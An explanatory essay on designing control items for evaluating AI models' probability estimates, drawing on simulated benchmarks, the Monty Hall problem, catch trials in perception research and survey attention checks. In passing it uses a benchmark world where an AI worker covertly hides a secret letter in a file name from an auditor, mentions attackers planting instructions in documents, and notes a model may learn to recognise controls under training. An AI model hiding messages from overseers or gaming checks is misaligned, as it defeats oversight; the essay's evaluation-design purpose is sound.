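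The improvement did not extend to every item. In one item, a version of the game-show puzzle known as the Monty Hall problem, the correct probability for one of the two remaining doors is 2/3. The model gave that door 0.65 before the adjustment, which was closer than its 0.58 afterward or Jev's 0.82. All three probabilities are above 1/2, so an evaluator who recorded only which door was rated more likely would have missed the differences.

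### How to hide the rule and keep the probability

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai et al., October 2026) shows how to calculate an exact probability even when the model never sees the rule that decides the outcome.

Each simulated world starts with a set of hidden factors and a probability for every combination of them. In the peer-review world, a submitted paper has eight qualities, including novelty, technical validity and clarity, each at level 0, 1 or 2. A fixed rule converts these levels into a score and adds a random adjustment to represent the unpredictability of reviewers. The paper is accepted if the total is at least 11.5, unless it has a serious technical flaw. Someone who knew all the factors, including the adjustment, could predict every decision with certainty.

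The uncertainty arises because the model sees only part of this. The memo never includes the adjustment. The easiest version of the world shows all eight qualities, the middle version hides novelty, and the hardest version also hides technical validity. Many combinations of hidden factors therefore produce the same memo, some ending in acceptance and some in rejection. The exact probability is

P(accept | memo) = (total probability of combinations that give this memo and end in acceptance) / (total probability of combinations that give this memo).

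The peer-review world has 216,513 combinations, so a computer can list them all. The covert-transfer world, where an AI worker may have hidden a secret letter in a file name, has far too many possible file names to list, but a formula gives the probability. The worker hides the letter half the time, at a known position. Suppose the auditor knows only that the secret is one of m equally likely letters, and that the letter at that position is one of them. That letter would appear there with probability 1/m if the worker hid the secret, and 1/26 if the file name was random. The probability that the worker hid the secret is therefore (1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26/(26 + m), or 0.765 when m is 8.

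Turning the visible facts into prose could easily make these figures inaccurate. Dai and colleagues prove that the probability stays exact if the memo meets two conditions.

The text must add nothing about the outcome beyond the visible facts. A writer who knew that a company was going to default might describe it a little more gloomily, and the tone would be evidence that the calculation had left out. The memos therefore come from a template filled in using only the visible facts.

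A reader must also be able to recover every visible fact from the text. If "adequate evidence" could mean either level 1 or level 2, the memo would fit more combinations than the evaluator had counted, and the correct probability would change. Each level therefore has its own fixed phrase, and no phrase contains another, since a program searching for "sound" would also match "unsound". Dai and colleagues specify a decoder that recovers the facts from a memo, and an evaluator can run a similar one on every item.

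Templates produce stiff prose. A language model could write more natural memos, but each would still have to meet both conditions, and an invented detail such as the recent departure of a finance director would violate the first. Every templated memo also includes eight details that affect neither the outcome nor the correct probability, such as the month of submission or the number of tables.

### A peer-review item worked by hand

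In a simplified version of the peer-review world, the memo reveals the paper's score and only the adjustment is unknown. The adjustment has these probabilities:

| Adjustment | 0 | +1 or −1 | +2 or −2 | +3 or −3 | +4 or −4 | +5 or −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each value | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The five positive values have a total probability of 0.14, and so do the five negative ones. A paper with a score of 12 reaches 11.5 unless the adjustment is negative, so its chance of acceptance is 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. A paper with a score of 11 needs a positive adjustment, so its chance is 0.14.

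If scores of 11 and 12 are equally likely given the memo, the answer is the average of the two probabilities, 0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.86 = 0.50. It is easy to average the scores by mistake, which gives 11.5. That score meets the threshold with no adjustment, so the answer would be 0.86. An evaluator who used 0.86 as the answer key would mark the correct answer of 0.50 as a serious error.

One sample memo from Dai and colleagues describes a theoretical paper with sound arguments, strong evidence and clear writing, but little novelty and a narrow topic. Under the rule for theoretical papers, validity contributes 4.0 points, evidence 3.6, clarity 2.2, reproducibility 0.8, and comparisons and robustness 0.7 each. The total is 12.0, so the correct probability is again 0.86.

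If the memo did not mention novelty, the score could be 12.0, 13.7 or 15.4, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25. The chances of acceptance at those scores are 0.86, 0.98 and 0.995. The correct answer rises to their weighted average, 0.926, because the memo no longer reveals the paper's weak novelty.

The healthcare company's 0.123 chance of default comes from the same method. In the credit world, a company defaults when its resources, plus a random adjustment, fall short of what it owes. From the memo's facts, this company has 3.5 units left after regular debt payments. The memo does not give the company's cash buffer (1, 3 or 5 units) or the loan principal coming due (1, 3 or 6 units). The adjustment is 0 with probability 0.76, +1 or −1 with probability 0.09 each, and +3 or −3 with probability 0.03 each. The table shows the chance of default for each combination, with the probability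 of each row and column in brackets.

| Cash buffer | Principal of 1 (0.48) | Principal of 3 (0.27) | Principal of 6 (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.45) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 3 (0.27) | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 5 (0.28) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Multiplying each entry by the probabilities of its row and column and adding the results gives 0.123. The top right cell contributes 0.109 of this, so nearly 90% of the risk comes from the case where the company has both a small buffer and a large repayment due.

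### How 16 models did, and whether examples helped

Dai and colleagues tested eight decision models and eight models that write text. Each model saw 25 memos with their outcomes and then estimated probabilities for 900 new memos in each world, all at the middle level of difficulty. They scored the models by average KL divergence from the exact probabilities.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in covert transfer and credit risk. Both write text and cost $2 per million tokens of input, plus at least $10 per million tokens of output. Perplexity Decider, a decision model that costs $0.02 per million tokens of input and nothing for output, was the cheapest in every world. Dai and colleagues also looked for models that no other model beat on both price and quality. They found 14 such results across the three worlds, ten of them from decision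 models. They ranked the models by averages and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

For the comparison, any answer below 0.001 was treated as 0.001 and any above 0.999 as 0.999. This changed 1,149 of the 42,300 answers, 731 of them from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Two models, Jev and GPT-5.6 Luna (an inexpensive model that writes text), were also tested with different numbers of examples. In credit risk, more examples helped both. In peer review, going from no examples to 50 reduced Jev's divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 but raised Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411.

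The peer-review world accepts 24.1% of papers, and by the benchmark's entropy figures, a forecaster who always answered with this base rate would have a divergence of about 0.36. With no examples, Luna did much better than that, so its general knowledge of what reviewers like must have helped. With 50 examples, it did worse than that forecaster, who read none of the memos. It may have read patterns into partly random outcomes, though the experiment did not test for this. An evaluator who plans to supply examples should therefore also run the items without them.

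### An unstated rule

Many items go wrong because the text leaves out part of the random process. The Monty Hall problem is the best-known case. A car is behind one of three doors. The player picks door 1, the host opens door 3, which has no car behind it, and the player may switch to door 2. The familiar answer is that the car is behind door 2 with probability 2/3.

Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, shows that the answer depends on how the host came to open door 3. The car was equally likely to be behind each door at the start, so each door's updated probability is proportional to how likely the observed event would be if the car were behind that door. Door 3 is ruled out, which leaves two cases to compare.

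| How the host opens a door | Chance of the event if the car is behind door 1 | Chance if it is behind door 2 | Probability that door 2 has the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the car, and chooses at random if both other doors are empty | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Falls against door 3 by accident, and it happens to be empty | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Avoids the car, and opens the lowest-numbered door he can | 0 | 1 | 1 |

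An item that only describes the host opening an empty door could have any of these answers. A model may reply 2/3 from memory of the famous version, or 1/2 on the assumption that the host opens doors at random. Even a carefully worded item can be disputed. Pynes argues in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls* that the accidental version, as Rosenthal describes it, is logically equivalent to the original.

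The version by Zhu, Xu and colleagues leaves much less to dispute. Their host knows where the prize is, always opens an empty door that the player did not choose, always offers a switch, and chooses at random when he could open either of two doors. They also do not reveal the number of the opened door, so the answer is 2/3 even if the host has a favorite door.

A coin item can fail for the same reason. Suppose a coin has landed heads in eight of ten flips, and the question is how likely heads is on the next one. The answer is 0.5 if the coin is fair, but (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 0.75 if every possible bias was equally likely beforehand. Unless the item states that the coin is fair and the flips are independent, an evaluator who expects 0.5 may penalize a model for a sensible inference. Zhu, Xu and colleagues tell the model to treat stated probabilities and assumptions as exact, and they specify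 in their die item that the die cannot land on its edge.

The missing fact may also be a base rate. In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) tested decision models on invented customer-support tickets. Their rule for a ticket's priority adds a point if the customer has a gold or enterprise account. In one test they deleted the account type, which left two possible priority levels, and Jev put an average of 0.89 on one of them. They expected a calibrated model to split its probability between the two, and they take this result as a sign that Jev's confidence does not follow the evidence. But the correct split depends on how many customers have gold or enterprise accounts, which the ticket does not state. If 89% of customers had ordinary accounts, 0.89 on the lower level would be correct. Adding to the ticket that half of all customers have gold or enterprise accounts would make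 it a known-probability item with a correct answer of 0.5.

### Hints in the wording

Sharma and colleagues also wrote deliberately misleading versions of their questions. One restates the priority rule but adds that most tickets are routine, "so 1 is the typical answer". Jev's accuracy on the priority question ranged from 71% to 95% across honest rewordings of the rule, and the misleading versions lowered it further.

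Besides distracting, such a remark in a probability item is evidence if it is true, so the evaluator has to recalculate the answer. If it is false, the item contradicts itself. Adjectives can have the same effect, since a coin described as "suspicious" is no longer clearly fair.

Sharma and colleagues check for hints by testing whether the answer can be guessed from the case without the question, or from the options without the case. They also search the case for the name of the correct option. For a known-probability item, the evaluator can delete the description of the experiment and ask only the question. If the answers still follow the correct probabilities from item to item, the question's wording contains hints.

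Repeated items can also reveal answers. The generator that Sharma and colleagues used for phishing emails had only about 590 distinct texts, apart from differences in numbers. Of their 500 test emails, 273 appeared word for word among 6,000 they had generated to train another model, so they removed the duplicates before training. An evaluator who supplies solved examples should likewise check that none matches a test item.

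### Real-world knowledge and too few examples

A simulated world can conflict with real-world patterns a model has learned. In the credit world of Dai and colleagues, 21.1% of companies default within a year, far more than in an ordinary year for real companies, so a model that relies on real default rates will give probabilities that are too low. In the peer-review world, a paper's number of references has no effect, but a model could reasonably treat having only five references as a bad sign. These answers are wrong under the simulated rules but don't prove that the model has bad judgment.

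The evaluator can avoid the conflict by using abstract items, such as Porcedda's questions about an unspecified event A. These work for arithmetic but are less like the substantive items. If realism matters, the evaluator can explain in the prompt that the cases are simulated and give the base rate.

The model may also have too few examples to learn the rule. In the hardest versions of the two worlds, the chance that a new memo's combination of facts appears among 50 examples is, on average, only about 3.8% in peer review and about 1.0% in credit risk. Irrelevant details make the memos differ even more.

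The number of examples needed depends on the rule. In the easiest covert-transfer world, GPT-5.6 Luna used 50 memos to write a program that classifies new ones. In one run, the program matched the rule exactly and made the best possible decision on all 500 test memos. But that rule only compares one letter with another, while the credit rule combines eight factors that interact with the state of the economy.

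The exact probability of 0.123 for the healthcare company is correct for someone who has read the memo and knows the rule. A model that has read the memo and 50 examples has less information, and even a perfect reasoner in its position would usually give a different number. A wrong answer on such an item measures how much the model learned from the examples and how well its general knowledge fits the simulation, so it is not a failed sanity check.

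An evaluator who wants a sanity check should put the rule in the prompt. The simplified peer-review item would then state the paper's score of 12, the threshold of 11.5 and the table of adjustments, and a capable model should answer 0.86. Asking about the same paper with and without the rule also helps to locate errors. A model that answers correctly only when given the rule can do the calculation but has not learned the rule itself.

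## How many controls to use and where to place them: lessons from catch trials

Evaluators have to decide how many control items to use and where to put them. Perception researchers face the same decisions with catch trials, which are trials without a stimulus. In a typical experiment, an observer reports after each trial whether a faint pattern appeared on a screen. On a catch trial the screen shows only the background, so "yes" is always wrong.

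A high hit rate (the share of "yes" answers when a pattern is present) may mean that the observer has good eyesight or is just ready to say "yes". Someone who says "yes" on every trial has a hit rate of 100%, even with closed eyes. Catch trials, which contain no pattern, help separate the two explanations by measuring the false-alarm rate, the share of these trials that get a "yes". Similarly, an AI model that flags every insurance claim as fraudulent catches every fraud, so evaluators can detect the problem only if they include honest claims.

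Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026), in *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, measured how much catch trials matter. For each of 69 people, they looked for the contrast at which that person could detect gray circles on a checkerboard with 70% accuracy. One common method makes the circles fainter after two detections in a row and stronger after each miss, and never shows an empty board. When tested at the resulting contrast, people were 84% accurate. They were 71% accurate with another version, which showed an empty board in half of the trials and adjusted the contrast according to accuracy on both kinds of board.

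Part of the gap arises because accuracy includes correct rejections of empty boards, which a method that counts only hits ignores. These observers were cautious and gave false alarms on only about 10% of empty boards. Someone who detects 70% of the circles and correctly rejects 90% of the empty boards is 80% accurate. But including catch trials was not enough by itself. A third method also showed empty boards in half of its trials, but it used preset contrasts instead of adjusting them during the test, and people tested at the resulting contrast were again 84% accurate.

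### Two ways to correct a hit rate

The older correction treats every "yes" as either a real detection or a guess. The National Academies' *Detection Sensitivity and Response Bias* calls this the high-threshold model and describes it as the dominant account of detection until the 1950s. Suppose that a pattern crosses the observer's threshold with probability p, and that the observer then always says "yes". On the remaining trials the observer notices nothing and guesses "yes" with probability g. Nothing crosses the threshold on a catch trial, so the false-alarm rate F equals g. The hit rate H is therefore

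H = p + (1 − p)F.

Subtracting F from both sides gives H − F = p(1 − F), so the share of patterns that the observer really detected is

p = (H − F) / (1 − F).

Signal detection theory drops the threshold and assumes that every trial, even a catch trial, produces some evidence of a pattern, because the senses are noisy. A real pattern adds to this evidence, and the observer says "yes" whenever the total exceeds a cutoff, k. In the simplest version, the evidence follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 on catch trials and d′ ("d prime") when the pattern is present, so d′ measures the observer's sensitivity.

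Let z(x) be the point on the standard normal curve with a share x of the area to its left, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The evidence exceeds k on a share F of the catch trials, which means that z(F) = −k. A pattern moves the whole curve to the right by d′, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting one from the other removes the cutoff:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The same two rates also give the observer's criterion, c. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, which reports that imagining a pattern makes people readier to say they see it, uses the usual formula:

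c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

This is the distance between the cutoff and the midpoint of the two curves. It is positive for a cautious observer and negative for one who says "yes" readily.

The two corrections can disagree about which of two observers is better:

| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, H | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate, F | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Corrected for guessing, (H − F)/(1 − F) | 0.75 | 0.83 |
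| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | −0.51 |

B performs better under the high-threshold model, but A performs better under signal detection theory. The models disagree because they predict different hit rates for A if it said "yes" as readily as B. At B's false-alarm rate of 0.40, A's hit rate would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.85 under the high-threshold model and 0.92 under signal detection theory, compared with B's 0.90.

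For human observers, experiments favor signal detection theory. The high-threshold model predicts that one person's pairs of H and F at different cutoffs will lie on a straight line, but the National Academies show that they lie close to the curve that signal detection theory predicts. That result may not carry over to a language model's yes-or-no answers. An evaluator who corrects a language model's hit rate is assuming something about how the model reaches its answers, and should publish H and F alongside the corrected rate so that readers can apply a different correction.

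Asking for probabilities lets the evaluator check the assumption. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) recommends that observers rate their confidence instead of answering "yes" or "no", because ratings give several pairs of H and F from the same trials. If a model states a probability for each item, the evaluator can count everything above 0.1 as a "yes", then everything above 0.2, and so on, and check the shape of the resulting pairs.

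Perception researchers can also avoid the problem by showing a pattern and an empty screen together and asking which is which. The observer has to choose one, so a tendency to say "yes" has no effect. Language models may still favor an option because of its position, so an evaluator who uses pairs, for example to test a judge model, should show each pair in both orders.

### How inserted cases change the other answers

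An observer's sensitivity is fairly stable, but their criterion for reporting a signal shifts easily. According to the National Academies, the criterion depends on the instructions, the penalties and rewards for each kind of answer, and how often a signal appears. Inserted trials change that frequency, so they can change the answers to the other trials.

Breast screening is a well-studied example. Fewer than 1% of mammograms show a tumor, and people tend to miss targets that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. Chen and Howe wanted to know whether inserting extra images with known targets would help.

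Chen and Howe compared two ways of using the same amount of work. The first copies the practice in the Australian state of Victoria, where two people search every image and a third settles disagreements. In the second, one person searches each image, and the time saved goes to searching extra images. Chen and Howe call these extra images catch trials, though catch trials usually contain no target and all of these do. Adding them raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, which takes about 71 extra images for every 100 originals.

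One experiment used a rotated letter T on a noisy background as the target. The other used a disk with a fuzzy edge, which looked more like a tumor. The results below are the odds that each measure was higher when the extra images were present. The last row instead gives the odds that people were more willing to report a target when those images were present.

| Effect of the extra images | Letters | Fuzzy disks |
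|---|---|---|
| More hits | 9.06 to 1 | 8.94 to 1 |
| More false alarms | 5.99 to 1 | Over 1,000 to 1 |
| Higher sensitivity, d′ | 3.24 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 |
| Readier to report a target | 11.36 to 1 | 11.36 to 1 |

The criterion probably moved in both experiments, but the evidence for better sensitivity was weak with the letters and absent with the disks. False alarms on the disks almost tripled, to about 20%. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

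The experiments provide limited evidence about the effect of target frequency. The participants were mostly students, not radiologists. They knew the extra images were coming and received feedback only on those images. The two arrangements also differed in how many people searched each image. The shift in criterion is still plausible, because the earlier studies that Chen and Howe review consistently found that people report more targets when targets are common. The results for sensitivity were mixed. In one study, short bursts of trials with frequent targets reduced misses but increased false alarms, leaving sensitivity about the same. Two later studies, of baggage screeners and of laboratory staff who look for cervical cancer, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. The effect of a burst faded within a few dozen trials.

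The kind of inserted case also mattered. When people were searching for tools, frequently seeing one tool helped them notice a rare one. But a water bottle on 44% of trials did not help them find a gun that appeared on 1%. If language models behave similarly, simulated companies would disturb forecasts about real companies more than a few coin tosses would, although simulated companies are a better test of how the model handles real ones.

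### How many controls to include

Using too few controls makes estimates inexact, as perimetry shows. In this eye test, a patient looks straight ahead and presses a button on seeing a light, and catch trials measure how often the patient presses without having seen one. Olsson, Bengtsson and colleagues (1997), in *An improved method to estimate frequency of false positive answers*, explain that these estimates are inexact because limited time allows only a few catch trials. *Fundus-controlled perimetry (microperimetry)* gives the same warning about tests with only around one catch trial a minute.

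If a patient presses the button on one of ten blank trials, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.3% to 44.5%. The patient may almost never press without reason, or may do so nearly half the time.

Evaluators of AI models usually hope to see no failures at all, and this result also says less than it seems to. If each control fails independently with probability r, the chance that all n controls pass is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for r gives

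upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model passes all 20 controls, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 13.9%. A model that failed 13.9% of such controls would still pass 20 in a row 5% of the time, so a perfect score cannot rule out a failure rate of about one in seven. With 60 controls, all passed, the bound falls to 4.9%. When the number of controls, n, is large, the bound is close to 3/n.

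| Independent controls | Upper bound if none fail | Chance of catching a fault in 5% of replies | Chance of catching a fault in 25% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 23% | 76% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 40% | 94% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 64% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The right number of controls depends on how often the fault occurs. If the prompt leads a model to report its confidence in its own verdict instead of the chance of default, most replies will be wrong, and ten controls will almost certainly reveal the problem. A parser that fails only when a model writes "1 in 6" may spoil one reply in 20, and 20 controls would miss that fault more than a third of the time. A sensible plan is to run about ten controls before the evaluation, fix any faults they reveal, and then include about 60 in the evaluation itself if occasional failures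 would matter.

These bounds depend on the number of controls, not on their share of the evaluation. If 10% of the items are controls, a 50-item evaluation has five and a 3,000-item evaluation has 300. The bounds also apply separately to each model and response format, so 60 controls divided equally among three formats provide only 20 for each. The bounds describe the failure rate on controls, which may be easier than the substantive items.

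Estimating an average error takes fewer controls. Suppose a model's errors on known-probability items, q − p, vary from item to item with a standard deviation of 0.10. Then an evaluator can estimate the model's average error to within about 0.04 with 25 items, and to within 0.02 with 100. If the evaluator only wants to know whether a format raises answers by 10 percentage points, 25 items are enough.

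### Repeated runs and zero false alarms

Running one control 60 times does not give 60 independent controls, because a model will probably interpret a phrase such as "at least two" the same way every time and so pass or fail all 60 runs. Repeated runs are useful for measuring how much the answer to one item varies, but they provide little evidence about items with other wording.

Statisticians have a standard approximation for grouped data like these. If an evaluator runs each control m times, for n answers in all, and the correlation between runs of the same control is ρ, then the answers are worth about

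n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Six controls run ten times each give 60 answers. If the correlation is 0.5, they are worth about 11 independent controls, and the upper bound after no failures is about 24% instead of 4.9%. If the model always repeats itself, they are worth six. A clean result gives no information about the correlation, because every answer is the same. The cautious choice is to count distinct problems, as Zhu, Xu and colleagues did when they treated the two orders of each item as one pair.

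Having few trials also makes d′ harder to calculate. If a model gives no false alarms, F is 0, z(F) is minus infinity, and d′ is infinite. Hautus compared two common remedies in simulations. One replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials used to calculate that rate. The other, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), even if none of them is zero.

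The log-linear rule was usually closer to the true d′, and its errors were always underestimates. The other rule could err in either direction, sometimes badly. For an observer with a true d′ of 1 who said "yes" on 95% of trials without a signal, its estimates averaged only 0.56 in experiments of 100 trials.

Neither rule makes up for too little data. Suppose a model correctly flags 40 of 50 faulty programs and none of ten sound ones. The log-linear rule gives H = 40.5/51 and F = 0.5/11, so d′ is 2.51. One false alarm would raise F to 1.5/11 and lower d′ to 1.92. A difference that size between two models could therefore come from a single answer. Adding sound programs would help much more than refining the correction.

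Some checks need no extra trials. *Fundus-controlled perimetry (microperimetry)* describes a device that records button presses made when the patient could not be responding to a light. An evaluator can likewise check every ordinary reply for errors such as a probability above 1 or two different numbers found by the parser. These checks cover the whole evaluation, but they cannot show whether a valid number is correct, so the evaluator still needs controls to test that.

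### Spreading controls across the evaluation

Perception researchers have no standard share of catch trials. In two of the four methods that Tarasi and colleagues compared, half of the trials had no pattern. Ungewiss, Mallot and Schiefer (2021), in *Response time and response time variability as indicators of response quality*, used 25% catch trials to detect false positives and another 25% to detect missed lights. In *Correlations between color perception and motor function impairment in children*, only about 10% of the stimuli were catch trials, each with a color so strong that even people with severe color blindness can see it. All the children passed every catch trial, which suggests that they understood the task but doesn't reveal any differences between them.

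There is more agreement about where to place controls than about how many to use. *An Open-source Static Threshold Perimetry Test Using Remote Eye-tracking (Eyecatcher)* describes a test with an average of 21 catch trials, mixed at random among the ordinary trials. Half were blank and half were as bright as possible, so the test could detect both people who respond when nothing is shown and people who fail to respond to something obvious. The catch trials appeared at the same places in the field of view as the ordinary trials, but they did not count toward the estimate of the patient's vision.

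All of these choices suit AI evaluations. Random positions spread the controls across a run, whereas a single block might test only the first hour. Using both controls that call for high answers and controls that call for low ones catches opposite faults. The controls should use the same prompt, response format and parser as the substantive items, but their scores should not count toward the main result.

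If an evaluation has several conditions, each one needs its own controls. *Retro-cue alerting effects on conscious perception across different levels of target visibility* spread its catch trials over the same six timing conditions as the trials with a target. Its correction for zero false alarms implies about 17 catch trials per condition. An evaluation that asks for probabilities both with and without web search should include controls in both conditions. Otherwise a fault in the search condition could look like an effect of searching.

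Controls can also disturb what the evaluator wants to measure. The *ISCEV and IPS guideline for the full-field stimulus test (FST)* covers a test of the faintest flash that a person can see after their eyes have adapted to the dark. Blank and bright catch trials both have a certain answer, but the guideline recommends blank ones and advises caution with bright ones, because a bright flash can undo the adaptation.

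### Probabilities instead of certain answers

The comparison with catch trials holds well for null items but is weaker for known-probability items. Answering "yes" on a catch trial is a false alarm, but an answer of 0.45 to a fair-coin question is off by 0.05. To count failures on known-probability items, the evaluator has to decide how large an error is too large.

The main lesson of catch trials is that a hit rate alone cannot separate sensitivity from readiness to say "yes," because it comes from only one kind of trial. Controls that all have the same true probability have a similar weakness. If the correct answer is 0.1 and the model gives 0.2, it may be pushing every probability upward or pulling them all toward 0.5. Adding controls with higher probabilities can distinguish these faults.

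| Correct probability | A model that pushes everything upward | A model that pulls everything toward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The upward push in this example multiplies the odds (the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen) by 2.25 each time. It resembles a change of criterion, since the model still ranks the items correctly but leans toward "yes". The pull toward 0.5 is excessive caution, which also preserves the ranking but makes the model's answers less extreme than the evidence allows. An evaluator who used only fair coins as controls would miss the second fault, and one who used only low-probability controls could not tell the two faults apart.

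A set of 60 controls could contain 20 with low probabilities, 20 with middling ones and 20 with high ones. If the substantive questions concern rare events, more of the controls should have probabilities of a few percent, where a small absolute error can matter most.

### Fresh contexts and shared ones

A person in an experiment remembers earlier trials and gradually learns how often the pattern appears. A language model that receives each item in a fresh context cannot learn this, so the number of coin tosses in the evaluation doesn't affect its answer to a question about a company. An obvious control may reveal to the model that it is being tested, but only in the call that contains the control.

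An evaluator who uses fresh contexts can therefore choose the number of controls by precision and cost alone, and the order of the items cannot influence the model. Spreading the controls over the whole run is still worthwhile, because during the run a provider may update the model or a server may start to cut off long replies.

The problem returns when items share a prompt. Evaluators often save money by putting many questions in one prompt, and models respond to the other material in it. In the simulated peer-review world, 50 solved examples more than doubled GPT-5.6 Luna's divergence from the correct probabilities. Unsolved controls reveal less than solved examples, but they still change the mix of questions. Suppose a prompt lists 100 companies, about five of which will default. Adding 20 fair coins raises the average correct probability from 5% to 12.5%. A model that adjusts its answers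 to the list as a whole could overstate the risk of default, much as people report more tumors when tumors are common.

Controls with the same average probability as the substantive items would reduce this risk. For example, if the substantive items average 0.05, the controls could have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.13. This set does not test high probabilities, so the evaluator can ask high-probability controls in separate calls with the same instructions and format.

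An evaluator can also measure the effect directly by running two versions of each prompt, one with controls and one with extra substantive items in their place, so that both are the same length. If answers to the shared questions differ more on average between the two versions than between repeated runs of one version, the controls are changing the results.

Batching questions also weakens the assumption that controls fail independently. If a model skips the third of 20 questions and misnumbers the later answers, that one mistake may make every later control fail. The evaluator should count this as one failure and base the sample size on the number of prompts, not the number of controls. A control near the end of the list is especially good at catching this mistake if its correct answer differs clearly from the answers to neighboring questions.

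Long agent sessions, in which a model works through many steps and keeps a record of them, are closer to a human experiment, because a question about marbles in the middle of a financial analysis becomes part of that record and may affect everything after it. Unlike a perception researcher, though, the evaluator can copy the record at any point, ask the control question in the copy, and let the original session continue without it. This tests the model in the middle of its work, with all the earlier material in view.

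Copies and fresh contexts don't help if a developer trains the model on the scores. Training changes the model itself, so what it learns from one item can affect its answers to others, even if it never sees them together. The share of controls then matters a lot. If half of the training items are fair coins, half of the reward depends on answering 0.5 to questions about coins, and the model may learn to recognize controls without improving on anything else. An evaluator should leave controls out of any score used for training and write new ones to test the model afterward.

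## Setting a pass rule and handling failures: lessons from attention checks

An evaluator who uses control items has to decide what counts as failing them and what to do with the results of a model that fails. Survey researchers face the same decisions with attention checks, questions with a known correct response that help identify people who are not reading. SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper by workplace psychologists, estimates that 5% to 15% of survey responses may show a notable lack of effort. Researchers often discard the answers of people who fail a check. In *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?*, Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues (2025) found that researchers used attention checks to exclude people in 42% of the 139 articles that one leading psychology journal published in 2019.

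### Three designs and their equivalents for models

An instructional manipulation check looks like an ordinary question, but the text above it tells people to do something else. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, introduced a version that seems to ask which sports people play. The instructions say to ignore the sports and click on the title. Failure rates ranged from 14% among students with a supervisor in the room to 46% in one later experiment.

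An instructed-response item includes an instruction to select a particular answer and usually appears in a grid of ordinary statements. The Association for Psychological Science gives the example "Select 'strongly disagree' for this item."

A bogus item has an answer that should be obvious to anyone who reads it. Curran and Hauser (2019) quote the example "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns", which they credit to Meade and Craig (2012).

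All three designs have equivalents for AI models:

| Design | Version for a model | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional manipulation check | A long memo about a company, with a sentence in the middle telling the reader to answer 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Instructed-response item | "Give 0.37 as your answer to this item." | 0.37 |
| Bogus item | How likely is a seven on a die numbered from 1 to 6? | 0 |

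The memo is a poor choice. Attackers plant instructions inside documents, so developers train many models to ignore instructions found there, and a model could fail this check by behaving correctly. The instructed answer and the impossible die roll are easy ways to test the parser and the direction of the scale, but they can't replace known-probability items because neither makes the model work out a probability.

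### Why attentive people fail

In *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, Silber, Roßmann and Gummer (2022) concluded that 61% of the people who failed their attention check had probably done so deliberately, although researchers usually take a failure to mean that the person did not read the question. Some people found such checks controlling or annoying, and more of them passed when the researchers gave an understandable reason for the check.

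The wording can matter even more. In *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures*, Lundmark, Silber and colleagues (2023) told some members of a German online panel to answer "strongly disagree" to the statement "I am an attentive person", regardless of their true opinion. A third of them failed. When asked afterward, 31% of those who failed said there had been no such request, 18% said they had deliberately ignored it, and 51% said they had followed it.

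In a second study, in Sweden, 69% of people passed the same check, but 94% passed a version whose instruction did not contradict the question. The contradiction therefore accounted for about four in five of the failures. Nearly everyone in both countries passed a check that required adding 2 and 3.

Other people read an item carefully but not in the way its writer intended. Curran and Hauser had people think aloud while answering attention checks, and some gave valid reasons for answers that a researcher would mark wrong. A model could likewise give a coin a 49% chance of heads because the coin might land on its edge. Whether that answer fails depends on how much error the evaluator allows.

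The position and format of a check also affect how many people pass it. YouGov varied both for a check that asked people to select both "very interested" and "not at all interested" in politics. Placing the check late in the survey raised the pass rate by about 7 percentage points, although YouGov had predicted the opposite. Removing a line break between the instruction and the question raised it by about another 7 points, and by more on small screens, where people may have had to scroll to see the instruction. Because YouGov assigned people to the versions at random, these differences can be attributed to the survey's design.

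An evaluator of AI models should record more than "pass" or "fail" for each control item. The record should distinguish a wrong probability from a refusal to give one and from a reply that the parser could not read, because only the wrong probability might be an error of judgment.

### Why careless people pass

Someone who clicks at random on a seven-point scale passes an instructed-response item one time in seven. They pass the leprechaun item three times in seven if the researcher accepts any degree of disagreement. Someone who ticks "strongly disagree" for every item always passes both the leprechaun item and the Association for Psychological Science's example. Meade and Craig found both random and nonrandom carelessness among students, and concluded that researchers need different measures to detect each.

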